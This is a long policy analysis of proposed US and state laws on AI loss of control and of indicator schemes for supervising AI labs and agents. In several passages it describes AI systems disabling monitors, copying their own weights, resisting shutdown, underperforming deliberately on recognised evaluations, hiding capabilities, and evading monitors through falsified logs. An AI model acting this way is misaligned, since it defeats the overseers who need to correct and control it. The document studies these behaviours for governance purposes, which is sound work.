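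Descriptions of the bill tend to make it sound narrower than it is. Three of the four kinds of incident in its text require no harm. Yet the sponsors' press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), refers in its full title to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power to order a shutdown when systems cause "certain catastrophic incidents".

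### A goal that nobody intended

The core test concerns the system's goal, not whether people can control it. If an agent pursued a goal its operator never wanted, that would be a loss-of-control scenario even if the operator stopped it within a second. An agent that nobody could recall would not meet the test if it did exactly what its operator intended, unless it did something on the list of examples.

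The test could also cover an ordinary misunderstanding. Suppose a hospital tells its booking agent to reduce the number of cancelled operations. The agent learns that frail patients' operations are more likely to be cancelled, so it stops offering them dates, and cancellations fall. The hospital's lawyers could argue that the agent pursued the intended goal by a bad method. An official could reply that the agent's goal had become avoiding frail patients, which nobody intended. The wording supports either reading, and the official's would put a badly written instruction in the same legal category as a model that disables its own monitor.

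The four examples might help a court narrow the test, since all involve disobedience or evasion. However, the bill introduces them with "including", which normally means a list is not complete.

Read literally, the bill's definition of loss of control would also cover a crime in which the agent does what its user asks. Suppose a thief tells an agent to empty other people's bank accounts, and it does. Neither the developer nor the company operating the service intended the theft. The bill mentions operators and users separately when it requires companies to notify people of an order, which suggests that a user's intentions don't count as the operator's. But the bill doesn't define "operator" separately, so a court could avoid this result by treating the thief as one.

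### What has to happen before an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". A loss-of-control scenario can qualify without causing harm, but the model must have misbehaved in real use. Tests don't count, so if a developer found in testing that its next model disabled its monitor in one run out of five, the Secretary could not issue an order until the model did the same thing outside a test.

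The exclusion makes sense because developers run such tests to find dangerous behaviour, and they would look less hard if each discovery could lead to a shutdown. But it also means the bill would give the government no power to act on the best early evidence. Because of the exclusion and the requirement that a company offer its system to others, it is also uncertain whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

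The bill's requirements for the companies' own preparations are more cautious. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated responses to "credible risk". A company might first slow a model down, then disable one of its abilities, then move customers to an earlier version, and shut the model down only if those steps were not enough.

The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules. An emergency order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the bill doesn't mention the harm that a shutdown would do to hospitals or banks. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime, so a service could be down for a week before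 anyone had reviewed the decision, whereas a bank may be able to tolerate only four hours of disruption. The order has no expiry date, but the company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that broke the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Those sums might not deter a company that earns billions of dollars a year, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

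### California's threshold and the federal copy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

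California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would not qualify on that ground. The developer might still have to report it if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't let any official stop a model.

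New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. The version that the state legislature first passed, in June 2025, also used a different test, counting a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" only if the episode was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That condition, which H.R. 9917 lacks, would have excluded the hospital's booking agent. Later amendments brought the New York law closer to California's.

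Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the House on the same day as Lieu's bill. The *FRONTIER Act* borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its numerical thresholds, and adds cyber weapons. It drops California's requirement that someone be hurt before a loss of control must be reported. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so developers would have to decide which episodes to report.

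The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". California left out this power. Covering internal use matters because a company could lose control of a model it has never sold.

The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk, not the disaster, to be present or impending, so the disaster could be years away. Any foreseeable and material risk that exists today would then qualify, and the emergency trigger would be hardly narrower than the general definition. A court might well reject this reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect. Until a court ruled, however, a Secretary could adopt whichever reading suited current policy, as successive American councils did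 with "threat".

The procedure is more detailed than in Lieu's bill, and it protects companies better.

| | SB 53 (California) | H.R. 9917 (Kill Switch) | H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | None | Pursuing a goal the developer or operator did not intend | None |
| Harm needed before a developer must report it | Death or bodily injury | None | None |
| Who can order a model to stop | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
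| Trigger for an order | Not applicable | An incident that has occurred | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| When an order lapses | Not applicable | No set date | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, with renewals |

The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. A final order would need a written finding with reasons, and each renewal would need a new finding. A company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company with a strong case might still lose several weeks. Courts could set aside a final order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", the standard under which MetLife defeated the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could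 face up to 10 years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hungarian news site Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Lieu pointed to the Commerce Department's use of an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because they could carry out cyber attacks. If officials will act anyway, a law that sets deadlines and provides for a hearing is better than one written to control exports.

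Before any emergency, the largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. For example, a model expected to bring $20 billion of benefits, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, would pass because the expected loss is $10 billion. This calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure and on a dollar value for the catastrophe, and there is no accepted value for a permanent loss of human control.

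### A department to prevent superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

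The bill tries to avoid the problem of proving that control has been lost by focusing on what a system can do. But superintelligence is also hard to define, and the sponsors have already changed their description of it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill, described a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Someone could argue that existing models already meet that test. Their release on the day of introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold, describing a system that "exceeds" humans across "most domains".

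Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. Crowell & Moring's account lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Laboratories could at least test for these abilities, though a capable system might pass by hiding them.

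The department's stated purpose is to "safeguard the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". This is much broader than financial stability and could include fraud, job losses or anything else that people fear from AI. Its listed tasks are narrower. It would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

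Britain gave its Financial Policy Committee an open objective but only a short list of limited powers. This bill would combine an open objective with some of the strongest powers a regulator can have, so the legal limits on those powers would matter a great deal. If the department did nothing, the pause would continue, whereas banks can carry on when their supervisor does nothing. A president who opposed AI development could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department without leaders, and one who favoured development could approve systems quickly on weak evidence.

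This reversal suits a harm that may be permanent, because delay does less damage than a mistake. But it would also hold back useful systems, including those that defend against attacks, and other countries would not have to stop. The sponsors want to address development abroad through international agreements and export controls, but no such agreement existed when they introduced the bill.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

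None of the federal bills had become law by early December. SB 53 remained in force, and New York's law was due to take effect within weeks.

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The old Congress is holding a "lame duck" session that ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

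Lieu's bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth most senior post, and he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill in the lame duck session. If it doesn't, he will be in a much better position to promote the bill in the new Congress, with a Republican co-sponsor.

The FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the bill could be combined with related ones for a December vote. But by the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

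They disagree mainly about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause. Trahan's new outline would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would also let states go further.

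The Sanders-Casar bill is before both chambers. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and the election improves its chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the government's standards institute to develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. Of these bills, it comes closest to addressing agent ecosystems, but it would provide guidance without creating a power to intervene.

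President Trump remains the main obstacle to federal legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026) reported that a White House framework published in March opposed any new federal body to regulate AI broadly. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lieu's bill has the better chance because it has Republican support and gives the new power to an existing department.

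### Should a mandate name this harm?

The main argument for naming loss of control in the mandate is that it may be irreversible. A supervisor who has to wait for deaths or large losses may find that the system no longer accepts instructions. Nagaraj and Lee's formula supports this argument, because in it monitoring contributes nothing when nobody can repair the harm. A mandate that covered only outages, economic shocks and security cascades would also give the supervisor no clear power over a model that had evaded its developer but not yet damaged anything.

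Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control, so researchers have to study harmless episodes to learn how one might start. H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act would require reports of these episodes, but California's law would not cover many of them.

The FRONTIER Act shows that a legislature can require the potential harm to be large without waiting for actual damage, because its test concerns risk. The Secretary would still have to show that a particular model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had a similar task with MetLife, but it could draw on records of failed insurers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.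 Fathom has an interest in a larger role for verifiers, but its point about timing is sound.

Opponents can argue that loss of control is very hard to observe. Inspectors have to infer a system's goals from instructions, records and behaviour, and a system that conceals its actions successfully leaves them nothing to report. False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice. Suppose people run 100 million agent sessions a day and ten of them involve a genuine loss of control. A monitor that catches nearly all ten but wrongly flags one ordinary session in 10,000 will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be genuine. Supervisors would do constant damage if they acted on every alarm, and would often be too late if they investigated each one first.

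The other objection is that a vague test gives an official wide power over speech and business. H.R. 9917 doesn't define a "high-stakes context", so an official might decide that an election is one, and that a chatbot criticising the government had departed from its developer's instructions. After any covered incident, the Secretary could also order a company to suspend users the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The company could appeal, but the bill gives those users no appeal. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out the worst abuses, but only if somebody challenged it.

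Both parties have shown some concern about this kind of pressure. The White House framework called for banning the government from "coercing technology providers" to alter AI content. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft bill that would have required a study of officials' pressure on AI companies (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

An earlier Senate bill, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require the Energy Department to test and approve advanced AI systems before release. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the bill's list of adverse incidents included loss-of-control scenarios alongside "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". That list is so broad that an official could use it to object to almost any successful product.

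These objections apply more to vague wording than to naming the harm. Most of the examples in H.R. 9917 are acts that investigators can often establish from records, such as a system changing a safety setting, disabling a monitor, opening its own weights or ignoring a command to stop. A law could let the supervisor issue orders only after one of these listed acts, and use the broader test of an unintended goal only for reports. A company that reported a booking agent's mistake would then face little risk of an order.

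The BIS study group's warning about detailed objectives applies to this solution. A closed list would omit ways of losing control that nobody has yet imagined, and a capable system might find one. The legislature could let the supervisor add acts to the list by rule. Each addition would lapse after a few months unless the legislature approved it. Britain has a similar arrangement for emergency Treasury orders about the Financial Policy Committee's powers.

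A list of acts by single systems would still not cover loss of control over an ecosystem, and the EU's Code has the same gap. Orders under both H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act apply to one developer's systems, so a supervisor would have to establish separate grounds for an order against each developer, even if no single model had done anything on the list.

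## Measuring instability, from the credit gap to AI safety buffers

The American bills on loss of control would let officials act after a particular event or on their own estimate of the risk. None relies on an indicator that rises while the danger is still building. Bank regulators have had one since 2010, and their experience is a good guide to how far a law can rely on such an indicator.

### The credit gap

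Banks tend to lend too freely in the years before a crisis and too little once the losses arrive. The countercyclical capital buffer is meant to counteract this by having regulators make banks hold extra capital during a lending boom and let them use it when the boom ends. The rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that agrees on international standards. According to its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the aim is to keep credit flowing when the whole financial system is under stress, as well as to keep each bank solvent.

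The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. Officials divide the total debt of households and businesses by GDP and subtract the ratio's long-term trend. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the reference rule gives a buffer of zero. If it is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for how risky they are). Between those points the buffer rises in a straight line:

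buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion, and its households and businesses owe €1,560 billion, or 156% of GDP. If the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion of capital.

National authorities don't have to adopt that figure, because EU law follows a principle of "guided discretion", which combines a rule with the regulator's judgement. Under the European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014), authorities publish the rule's result every quarter and should tell the public what information they used to set the actual rate. The ECB (2019) lists economic and financial variables and qualitative assessments as grounds for the regulator's judgement. In the example, a central bank could choose 0.5% because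 house prices were flat, or 2% because much of the new debt was in risky property loans.

Discretion is necessary because the gap can give a misleading signal. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current guidance, warns that the gap may rise simply because GDP has fallen. If GDP in the example dropped by 4% while debts and the trend stayed the same, the gap would jump from 6 points to 12.5. The rule would then require the maximum buffer in the middle of a recession, when banks should be using their capital.

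The guidance also lets authorities keep the buffer above zero in normal times, so that they can release it after a sudden shock unrelated to credit. An AI outage would probably be one of the shocks that the indicator does not predict.

### A trend that keeps moving

The main criticism of the credit gap is that nobody can measure it accurately at the time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, used 63 successive editions of American data to reconstruct what officials would have seen each quarter, and compared this with later estimates. The revisions were about as large as the gap. Corrections to the debt and GDP figures accounted for little of this. Most of it came from changes in the estimated trend, which depends on an assumption about whether the latest rise will last, and each new quarter of data alters that assumption.

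In the example, if later data put the trend at 154% instead of 150%, the gap was really 2 points and the buffer should have been zero. If they put it at 146%, the gap was 10 points and the buffer should have been at its maximum. Edge and Meisenzahl found that American officials following the gap would have had false alarms in late 2001 and mid-2003, and that acting on them would have held back the economy after the 2001 recession. The economist Josefine Quast adds that constant revision may damage a regulator's credibility, because a decision is hard to justify once the figure behind it has changed.

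Economists at the Bank for International Settlements replied to the critics in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They accepted that many criticisms had merit, but argued that some rested on a misunderstanding of the indicator's purpose. They wrote that, across many countries and crises, the gap had been a robust single indicator of growing vulnerabilities. A first estimate can give a useful warning even if it is later revised, and as Edge and Meisenzahl acknowledge, the Basel Committee's own figures used only the data available at each date. The reply is convincing about the gap's value as a warning, but less so about its use in deciding how much capital banks need. The European Systemic Risk Board itself called the method for turning the gap into a buffer "ad hoc".

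The economists could defend the credit gap only because they had a long record of crises to check it against. Nobody has such a record for AI agents, so a new indicator would start without the evidence needed to justify using it despite its flaws.

### Three measures for an AI laboratory

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a comparable system for AI models that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. It focuses on these models because laboratories often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and because few laws apply to internal models. Laboratories would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist teams with prepared response plans. Laboratories would also calculate three scores for each model, and worse scores would bring stricter controls.

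The first score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A measures its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R measures its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, also from 0 to 1. Because the score is a product, a very powerful model in a sealed environment would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models, since a laboratory can very quickly connect a sealed model to other systems.

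Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It multiplies each hour by a weight for the tester's independence and another for the tester's access. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for a high-volume connection and 0.2 for an ordinary user's connection. Mehta describes these access weights as placeholders.

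The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when given hostile prompts and long tasks. It covers whether the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint. A model that recognises a test could score well and then behave differently in use. Mehta cites research showing that advanced models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise.

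### Model X

The paper's appendix works through a hypothetical "Model X", a research agent used by about 400 of a laboratory's staff. It has broad access to tools but can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, but that is higher than a sealed model's because the agent writes to a software pipeline that feeds production systems.

Because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, Mehta scores autonomy at 0.55 to 0.85 and reach at 0.10 to 0.25. He uses the top of each range to decide the controls, so withholding information can lead to stricter controls for the laboratory.

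| Measure | Calculation | Result | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk, central estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute at risk, cautious estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted red-team hours | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | Standard test suite | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

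The weighted hours come from three groups of testers. The laboratory's own team spent 1,200 hours with full access, but its independence weight is 0.3, so its work counts as 360 hours. Outside contractors spent 400 hours, with weights of 0.7 for both independence and access, which gives 196. A national safety institute spent 80 hours and was fully independent but had limited access, which gives 32. In total, 1,680 hours count as 588.

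Model X fails on all three measures. The laboratory has to limit the agent's outward network connections to an approved list, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, hold back new users and tools, and pay for more independent testing.

The weights give the laboratory an incentive to let outsiders see more. It needs another 412 weighted hours to reach 1,000. To supply them, its own staff would have to work about 1,370 hours, or the institute would have to work about 1,030 hours over its limited connection. With full access, the institute would need only 412.

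Mehta calls these controls "buffers", but they work differently from bank capital. Nagaraj and Lee point out that capital absorbs losses after they happen because capital and losses are both sums of money. A bank that loses €2 billion can cover the loss from a €2.5 billion buffer. Extra hours of testing may make an accident less likely, but they don't provide money to cover the damage if one happens.

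### Watching the whole industry

Scores for single models would be microprudential, so Mehta adds two measures that cover multiple laboratories. His Capability Surge Index tracks how fast total compute at risk is growing at the most important laboratories. Officials would also watch how quickly models improve on standard agent tests and whether any has crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. The index would work like the credit gap. If it rose, the authority would have to consider stricter controls and explain its decision publicly, but could still reject them. Mehta would measure growth over weeks or a few quarters because AI develops much faster than a credit cycle.

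The index could miss the kind of change it is supposed to detect. It measures autonomy and reach against the industry leader, so if every laboratory doubled its agents' autonomy, every A and the total compute at risk would stay the same. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage, and the agent tests might still reveal the change. But the credit gap would be useless if it compared each country's debt only with the most indebted country's.

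The index could also rise without any increase in capability. Model X's cautious score is twice its central estimate only because the laboratory disclosed too little. If officials used the cautious scores and several laboratories became more secretive in the same quarter, the rise would look like a surge in capability.

Mehta also wants the authority to track links between laboratories, including shared model designs, overlapping training data, common cloud providers and tools, and staff who move between them. The authority would receive a warning if, for example, the same type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) worked on models from two or more laboratories within one reporting period.

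That warning would probably sound too often. Suppose each of ten laboratories has a 30% chance of being vulnerable to a new type of jailbreak, and their weaknesses are unrelated. There would still be an 85% chance that at least two were vulnerable. To learn anything about shared weaknesses, officials would need to know how often laboratories are vulnerable together by chance, and Mehta concedes that the measurements of links between laboratories "do not yet exist". Banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how closely banks were connected.

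### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta acknowledges that his analogy has limits. An auditor can check a bank's capital because its accounts have to balance, but there is no equivalent accounting identity for AI capability. Investors and trading partners constantly reprice a bank's risk, but nothing similar happens to the risk of a laboratory's internal model. The European Systemic Risk Board found that market prices were the best signal for releasing the capital buffer in most EU countries, so an AI authority would lack a type of evidence that bank regulators rely on heavily. A central bank can also act as lender of last resort when banks' buffers fail, but no institution can do the equivalent once a misaligned system has spread.

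His framework is also untested. The paper contains no experiments, and every threshold in the Model X example is illustrative. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot before any legal duties, and exercises in which one team simulates an attack or an accident and another responds. He accepts that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are, but argues that the pilot would test and correct the measures before anyone relied on them. This is a good reason to run the pilot before writing the numbers into a statute.

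The proposal's scope is a bigger problem for a stability mandate. The proposal excludes the agents that serve banks, shops and hospitals, and even if it covered them, its formula would give many of them low scores. An older model trained with 10²⁴ operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and the widest reach in the industry, would score 5 × 10²³, a hundredth of the level at which Model X enters the top tier. The agents that emptied the stock of surgical fluid in the earlier example could all have run on such models.

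### How firms would game the numbers

Any indicator that triggers costly controls gives firms a reason to improve the number without reducing the risk. Mehta considers this the most important weakness of his scheme and cites how banks behaved under the Basel rules. Large banks could use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and they chose assumptions that kept the total low. Regulators responded by requiring banks to use a figure of at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank now has to use €72.5 billion.

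A laboratory could do the same with compute at risk. If it rated Model X's autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.1, the score would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the top-tier threshold, without any change to the agent. To prevent this, Mehta proposes a published table of rules for assigning the two ratings, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. Laboratories would disclose their own score alongside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both.

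Red-team hours are even easier to inflate, because a laboratory can assign more staff to repeat old tests. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work, but somebody would have to judge whether 500 hours of testing repeated earlier work.

The credit gap has the advantage that no single bank can do much to change it, because it describes the whole economy. But a handful of laboratories would determine the Capability Surge Index. If five laboratories had equal scores and one halved its own by reclassifying its agents, the industry total would fall by 10%.

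### Counting agents

A supervisor of agent ecosystems would need indicators of the agents and of what they do. Four are worth considering, and the data behind them vary widely.

| Indicator | Some data today | What a supervisor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | EU financial firms list their technology contracts | Which agents run under each contract, and anything outside finance |
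| Share of traffic or transactions | Estimates of automated web traffic; reports from banks | A reliable way to tell agents from people and simpler bots |
| Concentration on a few models | The AI Agent Index of 30 products | How much work each product does, and which version it uses |
| Incident counts | Legal reports by large developers; public collections of news reports | The number of agents, and incidents nobody reports |

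None of the laws described so far creates a general register of agents. Such a register would first need a rule for counting them. If a shop runs one refund program that starts 5,000 separate sessions a day, the total could be one agent or 5,000. Counting the businesses that rely on agents for essential work would be easier and closer to what a stability supervisor needs to know.

The share of transactions that agents carry out would show how quickly an economic shock could develop. The equivalent figure in the earlier bank-run example was the 12% of household deposits that agents managed. Barr gave no real figure for agents in customers' accounts, and one would be hard to collect because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks much like the customer. The authentication Barr wanted as protection against fraud would also let banks count agents. Estimates of automated web traffic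 are a poor substitute because they include search engines and other programs that never buy or pay for anything.

Concentration is the most promising of the four because it directly affects how many agents could fail together. Competition authorities measure it by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results. If three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of agents, the total is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, which is also the chance that two agents picked at random use the same model. With 100 equally popular models, it would be 0.01.

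The AI Agent Index gives an early indication, since nearly all its products use one of three model families. But it gives a little-used product the same weight as one with millions of users. An average across all agents can also hide a monopoly in one service. If 100 of 1,000 agents release payments and all 100 use the same model, the figure for payments is 1, however diverse the other 900 are. A supervisor would need to calculate the figure separately for each essential service. Developers could also game it by selling one model under several names, so the supervisor would have to know which models share an origin.

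Incident counts are easy to misread. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law require the largest developers to report some incidents, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect others from the news. A stricter reporting rule would raise the count without making agents any more dangerous. If reports doubled while the number of agents tripled, the rate per agent would fall by a third, but nobody could calculate that without knowing how many agents there were. The count can also be low under the most dangerous arrangement, as with the 100 firms that shared one model.

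A law could already require regular figures on concentration, at least in finance, where firms report their contracts. Figures beyond finance would need a new reporting duty. In either case, the statute could borrow guided discretion by requiring the supervisor to publish the figure and explain its response. It would not set a level at which the supervisor must act, because there is not yet a history of failures from which to derive one.

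### Harm that monitoring cannot prevent

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm already implied that monitoring is no help when nobody can repair the damage. They also work out how the risk of an irreversible action builds up over time. If the action takes effect instantly, as when an agent publishes private records, a monitor learns of it only when it has already happened. The probability that it happens at some point within *T* years is:

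1 − e^(−hT)

Here *h* is the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that the event happens in any one year. The formula doesn't include the number of monitors, their accuracy or how often they check. If the hazard rate is 1% a year, the probability over 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, however many monitors the supervisor has.

Reducing the hazard rate itself does help. At 0.5% a year the 30-year probability is about 14%, and at 0.1% it is about 3%. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the way to reduce the rate is to put the dangerous action out of the agent's reach before the agent starts work. They give the example of trading firms, which block oversized orders before they reach the exchange because nobody can reverse a completed trade.

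The mathematics is simple, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee programmed the event in their simulation to happen independently of the monitors, so its probability stayed the same whatever the monitors did. The simulation shows that their formula is consistent, but it isn't evidence about real agents.

They assume that the action takes no time, but many actions that seem instant can be delayed. If a bank holds large payments for two hours and a monitor can spot a bad one in 30 minutes, monitoring works. Nagaraj and Lee agree, but they classify the two-hour hold as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is, because the hold only prevents bad payments if someone checks for them during it.

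They also assume that monitoring can't affect whether an agent gets into a dangerous state or how long it stays there. This is probably the weakest assumption for real systems. OpenAI's agents worked for days in the attack on Hugging Face, so there was time to notice. Suppose the whole 1% hazard comes from periods when an agent is already misbehaving, and these last ten days on average before anyone notices. A monitor that cut them to one day would reduce the hazard to about 0.1% and the 30-year probability to about 3%. Near misses also teach people which permissions to remove, which lowers the hazard for every other agent.

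Assuming a constant hazard matters most over long periods. If the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year as engineers learn, the 30-year probability is about 9%, and it never exceeds 10% however long the agents run. If the hazard instead rises by a tenth each year as agents become more capable and more widespread, the 30-year probability is about 81%. Nagaraj and Lee allow for a changing hazard by using its lowest value, which gives a minimum probability rather than a forecast.

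Nobody knows the yearly risk of irreversible harm, and it would take about 300 years without such harm to rule out a risk of 1% with 95% confidence. A law requiring a supervisor to keep the risk below a given figure would therefore set a target that nobody could check.

### What a supervisor can time and count

Nagaraj and Lee find that monitoring works for harm that people can still stop or reverse, provided that detecting and responding to a problem takes less time than the problem takes to get out of control. In one of their examples, a trading agent's borrowing starts to creep up and will break its limit in 20 seconds. A system that checks every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem with confidence, so it can act in time. One that checks every 30 seconds needs more than 17 minutes, which is too late even if it uses the same sensors.

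A supervisor can measure both times in a drill, without waiting for a disaster or estimating its probability. The drill resembles the impact tolerance tests that British banks already run, but it measures how fast people can stop a harmful service rather than how fast they can restore a useful one.

Adding monitors doesn't always help, even against reversible harm. Five programs that read the same activity log will all miss an attack that falsifies the log. Nagaraj and Lee show that if half of each monitor's error is common to all of them, combining any number of monitors cannot reduce the error below half that of a single monitor. A supervisor should therefore ask what each monitor observes, as well as how many the firm has.

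To gauge the risk of irreversible harm, the supervisor could count the permissions that make it possible. Suppose 200 businesses each have an agent that can move large sums abroad with no delay and no human check. If each agent adds 0.005 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster, the total hazard is about 1% a year. If half of the businesses introduce a delay long enough for a person to step in, the hazard falls to about 0.5%. Even if the 0.005 estimate were badly wrong, halving the number of agents with this permission would still halve the hazard, provided that the agents were equally dangerous and failed independently.

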